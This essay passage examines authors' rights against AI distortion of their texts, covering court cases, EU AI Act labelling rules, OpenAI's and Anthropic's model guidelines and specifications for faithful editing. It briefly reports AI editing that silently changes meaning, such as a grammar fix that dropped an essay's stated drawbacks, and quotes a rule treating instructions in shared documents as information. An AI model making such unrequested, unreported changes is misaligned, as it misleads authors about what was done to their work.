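A writer could also sue for defamation. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about a journalist's altered quotations, the Supreme Court held that changing someone's words amounts to a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes their meaning. An author would want roughly this test for a distorting edit. But she would also have to prove fault and harm to her reputation, so she couldn't sue over a flattering distortion. Fault may be hard to prove. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been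 accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and the company warned users about errors.

European law on publishers' rights may develop in a similar direction. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its articles. Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's highest court on the case in November, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. He says publishers worry about unpaid copying and about summaries that replace their articles. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), calls the case the first on generative AI to reach the court.

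Szpunar's test also depends partly on whether a chatbot's answer replaces the original article. According to Закон і Бізнес's *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the opinion, he distinguishes answers that merely retell facts from answers that recognizably reproduce an article's form, so that the user no longer needs the original. He also considers whether the chatbot got around a paywall or a technical block. A garbled retelling in new words would presumably be allowed. The opinion doesn't bind the court, which has yet to rule. It concerns publishers' rights, while moral rights are still left to each EU country.

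### One reader, one prompt

The right of integrity developed mainly for disputes in which someone altered a work and then published it. A chatbot may show an altered version to one person and never produce it again, and it is unclear whether this counts as publication.

Whether an AI's output reaches the public matters in the United Kingdom, for example, where a derogatory treatment of a book infringes the author's right only if someone publishes it commercially, performs it in public or communicates it to the public. The Munich judges readily found that ChatGPT's lyrics were public because anyone with an internet connection could have asked for them, regardless of how many people had. That reasoning works well for a famous song that the model has memorized, but less well for a summary of an article that a reader has pasted in, because no one else can call up that summary.

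The Hungarian court has asked the EU court about this. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes it, the case concerns answers partly identical to text on a publisher's website. Szpunar's approach, in Закон і Бізнес's account, is to ask whether the article's form systematically shows through when people ask relevant questions. An author could meet that standard by showing that a chatbot gets her book wrong in the same way for many users. One bizarre answer to one reader probably wouldn't be enough. (Defamation law is stricter, since a false statement to a single person can count as publication.)

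It can also be unclear who made the change. OpenAI argued before the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) that users were responsible because their prompts produced the lyrics. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models, and the lawyers' prompts had supplied no content. It accepted that responsibility might shift to a user who provokes an infringing answer.

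Most requests for a rewrite fall between those cases. A user who types "make this essay support the death penalty" has chosen the distortion, but it would be unfair to blame someone who types "fix the grammar" and gets back an essay without its main reservation, at least until he publishes the result under the author's name. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if the use of articles is part of its business model or if it failed to take proper steps against infringement. Google's AI headlines in Discover appear without a prompt from users, so it would be hard for Google to blame users for them.

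Companies may also argue that they keep no altered copy. The Munich judges found that this didn't matter for the right to make a work available to the public, because it was enough that people could call up the lyrics. In any case, ChatGPT had saved the answers in users' chat histories.

American law has given more weight to the absence of a stored copy. In *Lewis Galoob Toys v. Nintendo* (1992), a federal appeals court considered a device that altered video games during play, such as by giving a character extra lives. The judges found no infringement, partly because the device didn't store the altered game in any concrete or permanent form.

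For authors, the main problem with a missing copy is the lack of evidence. GEMA could itself ask ChatGPT for the lyrics and take screenshots. But a novelist will probably never find out that a chatbot has misdescribed their book to a stranger.

### Clean Flicks and the Family Movie Act

When American courts and Congress dealt with uninvited edits to films, their answer depended largely on whether anyone made a permanent copy. CleanFlicks, a film-cleaning company, bought an authorized disc for every edited copy it sold or rented. It argued that the studios therefore lost nothing and might even gain customers.

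In *Clean Flicks v. Soderbergh* (2006), Judge Richard Matsch ruled that Clean Flicks had infringed the studios' rights to copy and distribute their films. He rejected the fair use defense and held that the edited films weren't derivative works, in both cases because removing scenes added nothing new. He also accepted that the edits did irreparable harm to the films' artistic expression, which is close to the language of moral rights.

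But the rights he enforced belonged to the studios. Although the case is named after the director Steven Soderbergh and several directors took part, none of them could have used the ruling against a studio that made the same cuts. Rai had the same problem with Eros over *Raanjhanaa*.

Congress had meanwhile protected a method that left the disc unchanged. ClearPlay, another Utah company, sold software that made a DVD player skip scenes or mute words. The Family Movie Act of 2005 allows a member of a household to have "limited portions" of a film skipped or muted during private viewing at home. The film must come from an authorized copy, and the software may not add or replace content or create a fixed copy of the altered version. To be safe from trademark claims as well, the software's maker must show a notice before each film that the performance differs from what the director or copyright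 holder intended.

Courts have enforced these conditions. VidAngel, a later company, decrypted discs, stored the films on its servers and streamed filtered versions. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that the Act didn't protect VidAngel, because the streams didn't come from an authorized copy.

The Act doesn't apply to text, but it is a useful model for tools that readers use at home. An e-reader that hid violent paragraphs at a parent's request would fit the model well. A chatbot that rewrote those paragraphs wouldn't, because it would replace the author's words and might also save the result.

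The ban on additions is the most valuable part for authors because it keeps viewers from crediting the director with anything he didn't film. Cuts can also mislead, as the ferry pilot's abridged memoir shows, but the notice reduces that risk. Most chatbots carry only a general warning that they make mistakes, which doesn't explain how a particular summary differs from the book.

### Proposals for reform

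One proposal is to recognize more creators as authors. A 2010 bill in India would have made the principal director a joint author of a film, but the idea was dropped. SpicyIP reports that a parliamentary committee considered only how the change would weaken producers, not what directors contributed. Under the bill, Rai could have brought an integrity claim, though he would still have had to prove harm and overcome the alleged waiver.

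In its 2019 report *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity*, the U.S. Copyright Office suggested that Congress consider smaller changes instead of a general moral rights law, such as letting authors sue under trademark law when someone misrepresents who wrote a work, and letting them sue people who knowingly remove or alter credits to hide authorship. These changes would help with false credits but would do little about a distorted work that appears under the author's correct name.

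British law has a separate right against false attribution, which doesn't require proof of harm to reputation. In 1998 the politician Alan Clark used it against the *Evening Standard*, which had published spoof diaries under his name and photograph. The real writer's name was also on the page, but the judge thought the diaries would still mislead many readers. An author could try the same argument against a company that publishes AI text as hers. It is less clear how much of her own text a company would have to change before the result was no longer her work.

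The legal scholars Bambauer and Woods argue that American law will resist reforms that strengthen moral rights, and history supports them. When the United States prepared to join the Berne Convention in 1988, Congress declared that existing law was sufficient. The integrity right it later gave visual artists is narrow, and it soon repealed its rule requiring labels on altered films. Studios and publishers also have an interest in being able to alter what they own.

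Free speech is a better reason than commercial convenience to resist a law against inaccurate summaries. Critics, teachers and political opponents summarize books badly every day, and such a law would let authors sue many of them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a false statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection as a critic's review, but a law that applied only to machines would still affect the people who use them to write.

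A law about attribution would be easier to defend than a law about summaries. It could stop a company from continuing to present a materially altered text as an author's own after she has objected, but let the company publish it without her name. The Munich judges described a similar remedy for German authors who can't or don't want to stop an adaptation. If this modest right covered directors, Rai couldn't have stopped Eros from releasing a version in which his hero survives, but he could have made the studio take his name off it.

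## Writing a specification for faithful transformation

The law doesn't prevent most unwanted edits and inaccurate summaries, so authors depend largely on the instructions that people and companies give their AI systems. An instruction like "Improve this" lets the model decide nearly everything about the edit. A specification is a more exact set of instructions that someone can later check the result against.

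### The parts of a specification

The first part of the specification identifies who is requesting the change, because the permission needed depends on who asks. An author can approve any change to her own draft. A publisher should have a contract that clearly covers this kind of edit or, better, a recent message from the author approving it. A platform usually has no agreement with the author, so its specification should forbid new wording wherever readers expect hers, such as in the headline above her byline. A reader who wants a private summary needs nobody's consent but shouldn't post the result as the author's words.

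The system often can't verify whether the requester is the author. Someone who pastes in "my essay" may have copied it from a magazine. It makes sense to ask who wrote the text only when the answer would change the result, for instance when the requester wants the essay's conclusion reversed.

The specification should next list what must not change. "Preserve the meaning" is too vague to check, and a general request to preserve the voice helped only partly in van Nuenen's experiment. For most nonfiction, the list should include the author's claims, how sure she is of each, her position, and who said what. It should also include deliberate ambiguities, which usually only the author can identify. A novelist might write "never settle whether the ghosts are real", while an engineer writing a manual wants every ambiguity removed.

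The specification should describe the permitted changes just as concretely. Permission to cut an article to 800 words, for example, doesn't include permission to reorder its argument.

The specification also needs a rule for doubtful phrases. The system should not guess, because a wrong guess may put a false statement in the author's text without her noticing, whereas leaving the phrase alone usually does no worse than preserve an existing error. But if the system asks forty questions about a two-page letter, people will learn to click "accept all". It should therefore ask only when the possible readings differ in meaning, and otherwise leave the phrase as it is.

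Human copyeditors already work roughly this way. *The Chicago Manual of Style*, the standard handbook for American book publishing, recommends editing lightly and leaving unusual figures of speech alone. It says a copyeditor should know when to make a change and when only to suggest one.

The last part of the specification is disclosure. The author needs a list of every change, and the public needs to know whether a machine wrote the words, whether the author approved them, and where to find the original.

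### A grammar edit

This specification is for an author who wants her own essay proofread:

| Instruction | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| Correct errors of spelling, grammar and punctuation. | Mostly. A grammar checker can look for remaining errors. |
| Leave all other wording alone, including slang, fragments and repetition. | Partly. A program can find every change but can't always tell whether it fixed an error. |
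| Don't touch numbers, names, quotations, negations or hedges. | Mostly. A program can block changes to quoted text and listed words, but it will miss unusual hedges. |
| If a correction could change the meaning, leave the text and ask. | No. A program can count the questions but can't tell which ones are missing. |
| Return each change separately, with a reason, and apply none without approval. | Yes. |

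Some errors can't be corrected safely without knowing what the author meant. In "The nurse's never signed the form", the apostrophe is wrong, but the author could have meant one nurse or several. A system that deletes the apostrophe without asking may blame several nurses for one nurse's mistake. Under this specification, the system would leave the sentence unchanged and ask which the author meant.

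An author can adapt the table. Someone writing in her second language might allow changes to unidiomatic phrases but ask for an explanation of each one. A novelist might add that comma splices in dialogue are intentional.

### A public summary

A summary needs a different specification, because nearly all the wording will change and the author may never see it. This one is for a news platform that has the publisher's permission:

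| Instruction | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| Include the author's main point and present it as hers. | No, unless she has supplied the main point. Then a second model can look for it. |
| Attribute every other claim to the person who makes it in the source. | Partly. A program can match names, and a model can check who said what. |
| Keep each claim's certainty and its limits of place, time and group. | Partly. Numbers and dates are easy to check, but certainty is harder. |
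| Add no outside information, except in a separate note. | Partly. A claim checker can flag unsupported sentences. |
| Leave open what the author leaves open, and don't give away an ending. | Only if someone has listed these points beforehand. |
| If a remark might be a joke, leave it out. If it might be the main point, ask an editor. | No. |
| Label the summary as AI-written, link to the original, and offer a way to report errors. | Yes. |

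A summarizer can omit a puzzling sentence that a proofreader would leave in place. If the system can't tell whether the Hillside columnist sincerely admires the trade in old Nokias, it can omit the trade, but it can't omit her complaint about the pupils.

Most of the lines in a specification that a program can fully check are about form. The author can make some of the others easier to check by writing down her main point in advance, as in the test against stated intent. One sentence from her would let a second model check whether the transformed text leaves out that point, which would be the most important omission.

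### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, a model asked to transform a text, such as by translating or reformatting it, should change only what the requester asked it to change. The model may suggest other changes but should make them easy to tell apart from the requested work. OpenAI last announced an update to the *Model Spec* on August 18, 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* lists no change to this rule.

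Anthropic relies on a broader principle. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for its model Claude, asks the model to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". Suppose someone asks for typos to be fixed in a report that contains the same paragraph twice. Fixing the typos without mentioning the duplicate would be too literal, and restructuring the report would be too liberal. The constitution also says a good professional stays within the task, points out apparent mistakes and respects the other person's decision. A good copyeditor would therefore fix the typos and mention the duplicate.

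Anthropic says it generally prefers principles to rigid rules because models can apply principles to new situations, while rules can fail in cases nobody foresaw. It concedes that rules make behavior more predictable and easier to test. For a grammar edit, a rule like OpenAI's is the better choice, since most violations show up when you compare the original with the edited version. A summary needs more judgment, because no rule written in advance can identify what matters most in every source text.

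Models don't always follow the rules they are given. In tests of the whole Model Spec, OpenAI found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover behavior from tone to safety, so they don't measure how often the models overstep when they edit. Abdulhai's grammar edit that removed mention of the drawbacks of self-driving cars would have broken the rule, whichever company's model made it.

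Neither document gives an absent author any authority over the model. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. By default, pasted text and attached files have no authority. Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions inside a shared document as information. This is a sensible protection against hidden commands, but it means a note such as "please don't shorten this poem" isn't binding. Claude should still consider the interests of people other than the requester, so it might mention the note.

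Developers can also cause distortions that the user didn't ask for. A publishing company might build an editing tool on an OpenAI model and instruct it to soften criticism of advertisers. Under the Model Spec, the model must not quietly apply such an instruction in a way that misleads the user, unless the developer has marked the instruction as confidential. That exception is too broad for editing tools, because an author can't properly approve an edit if the tool hides the reason for it.

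### What the European Union requires companies to mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act uses a similar distinction between light and heavy edits for another purpose. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on the output that identifies it as AI-generated or manipulated. The duty doesn't apply to assistance with standard editing or to output that doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning.

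Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published on July 20, an edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially changes a text in ways that affect its "meaning, style or intent". Grammar correction and minor stylistic polishing need no mark. Summaries need one, as do paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning beyond minor correction. Because style counts too, many of the rewritten stories in van Nuenen's experiment would probably need a mark.

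Two of the exemptions look odd after the disputes over films and novels. The European Commission counts converting a black-and-white film to color as a minor alteration, although a French court held that coloring *The Asphalt Jungle* violated its makers' rights. The Commission also exempts AI translations, which it added only in the final version, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The exemptions make more sense given that the marks are meant to help people recognize synthetic content, since people rarely mistake a color version of an old film for a recording of something that never happened. The Commission also notes that a label doesn't affect whether content is legal under copyright law, so an exempt edit can still infringe an author's rights.

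Because one chatbot can make both light and heavy edits, whether the exemption applies depends on the particular output. To apply it exactly, a company would have to measure how far each edit changed the meaning, which existing checkers do badly. Marking every output would be simpler, but then a novel with three corrected commas might carry the same mark as one that a machine wrote. Watermarks also usually work by nudging the model's choice of words into a detectable pattern, which is impossible when the model copies an author's sentence exactly.

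Organizations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to visibly label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text published to inform people on matters of public interest. They are exempt if people have reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the reviewers must examine the substance, so a spelling check isn't enough. This requirement protects readers fairly well, but it does less for a reporter whose editor uses AI to rewrite her article and then checks only the facts, because the newspaper can publish the new version without a label.

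Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to start marking their output, so for most well-known chatbots the duty is only days old. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, published on June 10, to show that they comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate in July. Tech Policy Press notes that the code doesn't prescribe a single marking technique. Reed Smith lists a further deadline of February 2, 2027, for making watermark detection work across systems. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

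### Technical means and their limits

Software can enforce part of a specification. For a grammar edit, the model can return a list of proposed changes instead of a new essay. Each item contains the exact passage, its replacement and a reason, such as "ought to of", "ought to have" and "wrong verb form". If the author accepts a change, a program finds the passage in her file and replaces it. The rest of the text stays identical because the model never regenerates it.

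This method controls where changes occur but not whether they are good. For example, replacing "may cause" with "causes" is a small edit that turns a possibility into a definite claim. The program can hold any proposed edit that touches a protected word, such as "may", "not" or "most", until the author reviews it separately, though this will sometimes delay a harmless correction involving the month of May. The test of repeated edits also showed that letting a model change single passages with tools doesn't by itself prevent corruption.

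A second pass can check whether the edit preserved the source's claims. Before the edit, a model lists the claims and the author marks the important ones. Afterwards, another model compares the old and new wording of each claim side by side and answers narrow questions, such as which version sounds more certain. The program should send any problems to the author, since an automatic repair would be another unsupervised rewrite.

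Suppose an edited report contains 200 claims, five of them distorted, and the checker has an 80% chance of catching each distortion and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of the other claims. The author would get about four real warnings and ten false ones, a useful list that is much shorter than the report. But if the errors are independent, the chance that the checker catches all five distortions is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%, so the absence of further warnings is weak evidence that nothing else is wrong.

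For summaries, it helps if the system links every sentence to a source passage and a program confirms that the passage occurs in the source. The passage may still not support the sentence. Nelson Liu and colleagues tested four AI search engines in 2023 and found that their citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences. Current systems should do better, particularly with a single source, but links still can't reveal an omission. They also protect only readers who follow them, and most don't. Showing the passage next to the sentence would let readers compare the two without clicking.

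Companies can also train models to make fewer needless edits. Researchers on grammar correction often combine precision *P* and recall *R* into one score:

F = (1 + β²) *P* *R* / (β² *P* + *R*)

A β of 1 weights precision and recall equally, while the usual choice of 0.5 gives more weight to precision. This choice can change which behavior scores higher. When researchers banned paraphrasing, the small model Qwen3-8B gained precision but lost recall. Its score rose slightly with β at 0.5, from about 0.45 to 0.47, but fell from 0.46 to 0.37 with β at 1. Using the β = 1 score as a training reward would teach this model to go back to paraphrasing.

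Even the better score penalizes an unnecessary synonym as much as a deleted "not", so a reward for faithful editing needs an extra penalty for changed claims. Companies also have a commercial reason to hesitate to limit edits, because the writers in Röttger's experiment tended to find larger changes more acceptable. Companies could instead offer lighter editing as a setting that authors can choose.

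### Preferences attached to a text

An author who isn't present could in principle attach her wishes to the text in a form software can read. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on such signals. Websites would use them to state which AI uses of their content they accept.

The work is unfinished. The August draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) carries a warning that its contents don't reflect a consensus of the group. The IETF's status listing, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, shows that a companion draft on attaching the preferences to web pages has expired. According to an IETF meeting summary, the group also removed disputed terms about AI output and search from its drafts. Those terms were the closest to what a misrepresented author cares about. The summary compares the project to robots.txt,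 the file in which websites ask crawlers to avoid certain pages, and nothing technical forces a crawler to obey.

Publishers and technology companies launched a standard called Really Simple Licensing in September 2025 and released its first full version that December. It lets a website publish terms and prices in a machine-readable license. The website can, for instance, permit search indexing, forbid AI training, or charge each time an AI system uses an article in an answer. A publisher could also use the license to refuse AI summaries, and could sue over a breach or ask its hosting company to block unlicensed crawlers.

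These systems mostly govern whether a company may use a text, not how faithfully it must represent it. An author can't use them to say "summarize this, but keep my doubts and don't reveal the ending". A vocabulary for such instructions could be short, perhaps with fields for the main point, protected passages and a preferred summary. The preferred summary would be especially practical, since a platform could print the author's own sentence instead of generating one. It would also invite abuse. For example, a company accused of pollution could write a misleading summary of its own report. Platforms should therefore say who wrote the summary and let readers ask for an independent one.

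Most preferences would also get lost when someone copies the text. A signal on a newspaper's website doesn't travel with the paragraphs a reader pastes into a chatbot. And the website's owner usually sets the signal, so a reporter who disagrees with her newspaper has no say.

### Filmmaker Mode

Television makers already offer a setting that preserves filmmakers' choices. Most films run at 24 frames per second, and many televisions generate extra frames to make motion look smoother. Many directors dislike this because it makes a film look like low-budget video. In 2019 the UHD Alliance, a group of studios and electronics companies, announced Filmmaker Mode with support from directors including Martin Scorsese, Christopher Nolan and Patty Jenkins. The setting turns off motion smoothing, added sharpening and noise reduction, and keeps the film's frame rate, proportions and intended colors.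 Viewers can select it themselves, and some televisions switch to it automatically when the film carries a signal.

Filmmaker Mode works without anyone deciding what a film means, because the manufacturer knows what processing its television adds and can turn it off. News feeds and e-readers could offer a similar switch that disables machine-written headlines, silent updates and changes of tone, and shows the text as the author published it. Viewers can still turn Filmmaker Mode off, so it doesn't give directors the control over private viewing that Woody Allen wanted.

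The comparison with television fails when a reader needs a new text. A viewer can turn off a television's processing and watch the original signal, but someone who can't read Polish needs a translation to read a Polish novel.

Filmmaker Mode also had a problem in bright rooms. Directors approve their films in dark rooms, so night scenes can be almost invisible in sunlight. In 2025 LG introduced a version that adjusts the picture to the light in the room. This changes the image to preserve what the director wanted people to see, and similar compromises are possible for texts.

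### A reader who needs simpler text

A man with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, may need to understand an article about his treatment. If he can't follow the original, its careful wording is useless to him. His right to decide about his own treatment also seems more important than the author's attachment to her sentences.

The author's best argument against simplifying a text is that the reader could be harmed by what simplification removes. If "some patients may recover speech within a year" becomes "you will speak again in a year", the new sentence is easier to read but false. In an essay or a poem, the difficulty may also be deliberate.

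The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013, an international copyright treaty, is a good model for a compromise. It lets certain organizations make accessible copies for people who are blind or have other print disabilities, but the copies must respect the integrity of the original, with due consideration for the changes that accessibility requires. The treaty may not cover simplified wording, but the principle suits that case well. The specification should let the system change sentence length, vocabulary and most of the voice, but require it to preserve the claims and their certainty. Short words can express uncertainty, as in "Some people can speak again after a year. Doctors don't know if you will." For a poem, the system should call its version an explanation and keep the poem next to it.

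### An author whose text is false or harmful

Suppose a health blogger tells readers to stop taking their heart medication whenever they have a fever, and someone asks a chatbot to summarize the post. The argument for correcting the advice is that the reader might follow it. A summary that repeats it in clear, confident prose may be more persuasive than the original post.

The case for fidelity is that people often need to know exactly what a bad source contains. Someone reading a summary of a blogger's dangerous advice about medication may be a doctor, a journalist or the daughter of a patient who trusts the blogger. If the summary quietly replaced the advice with "talk to your doctor about your medication", it would make the blogger look responsible and leave the daughter unaware of the danger.

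The system can serve both kinds of reader by reporting the advice as the blogger's and adding a separate warning in its own name. This is compatible with OpenAI's Model Spec, which generally lets models translate or summarize sensitive material that the user supplies, on the assumption that the user already has it. The system should reserve such warnings for clear errors with serious consequences, because adding one to every disputed opinion would turn its output into hostile commentary on other people's essays.

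If the blogger herself asks for an edit, the system should tell her about the error, as a copyeditor would. If she insists on keeping it, the system can openly refuse to polish the post, which leaves her words as they were. Secretly weakening the advice would be safer for her readers in the short run, but then she couldn't trust any edit, and neither could authors whose unpopular claims are true.

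### An author who cannot be asked

A family finds a soldier's letters from 1916, full of misspellings, and asks a chatbot to clean them up for a grandchild's school project. A rule that every change needs the author's consent would prevent any edits because the soldier is dead, whereas a living author could agree to them. Yet he might have been embarrassed by his spelling, and the child may give up on a letter she can't read.

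On the other hand, he can't object if the system gets him wrong. "We was all rite last nite" might become "We had a quiet night", which sounds like an officer's report. The spelling is also evidence of how he spoke and how much schooling he had, and a correction might erase a joke only his wife would have understood.

Van Camp's principles help when something is known about the author's wishes or the alternatives he had, but they give little guidance here, since most people never leave instructions about their spelling. Editors of historical documents often solve the problem by making two texts. One reproduces the writer's spelling, line breaks and deletions, and the other modernizes them for easier reading. An AI system can easily produce the second text so that the grandchild can read the letter aloud. It should work from the first text and not replace it. The specification can allow corrected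 spelling, forbid new words, and require a question mark in brackets wherever the handwriting or the meaning is uncertain.
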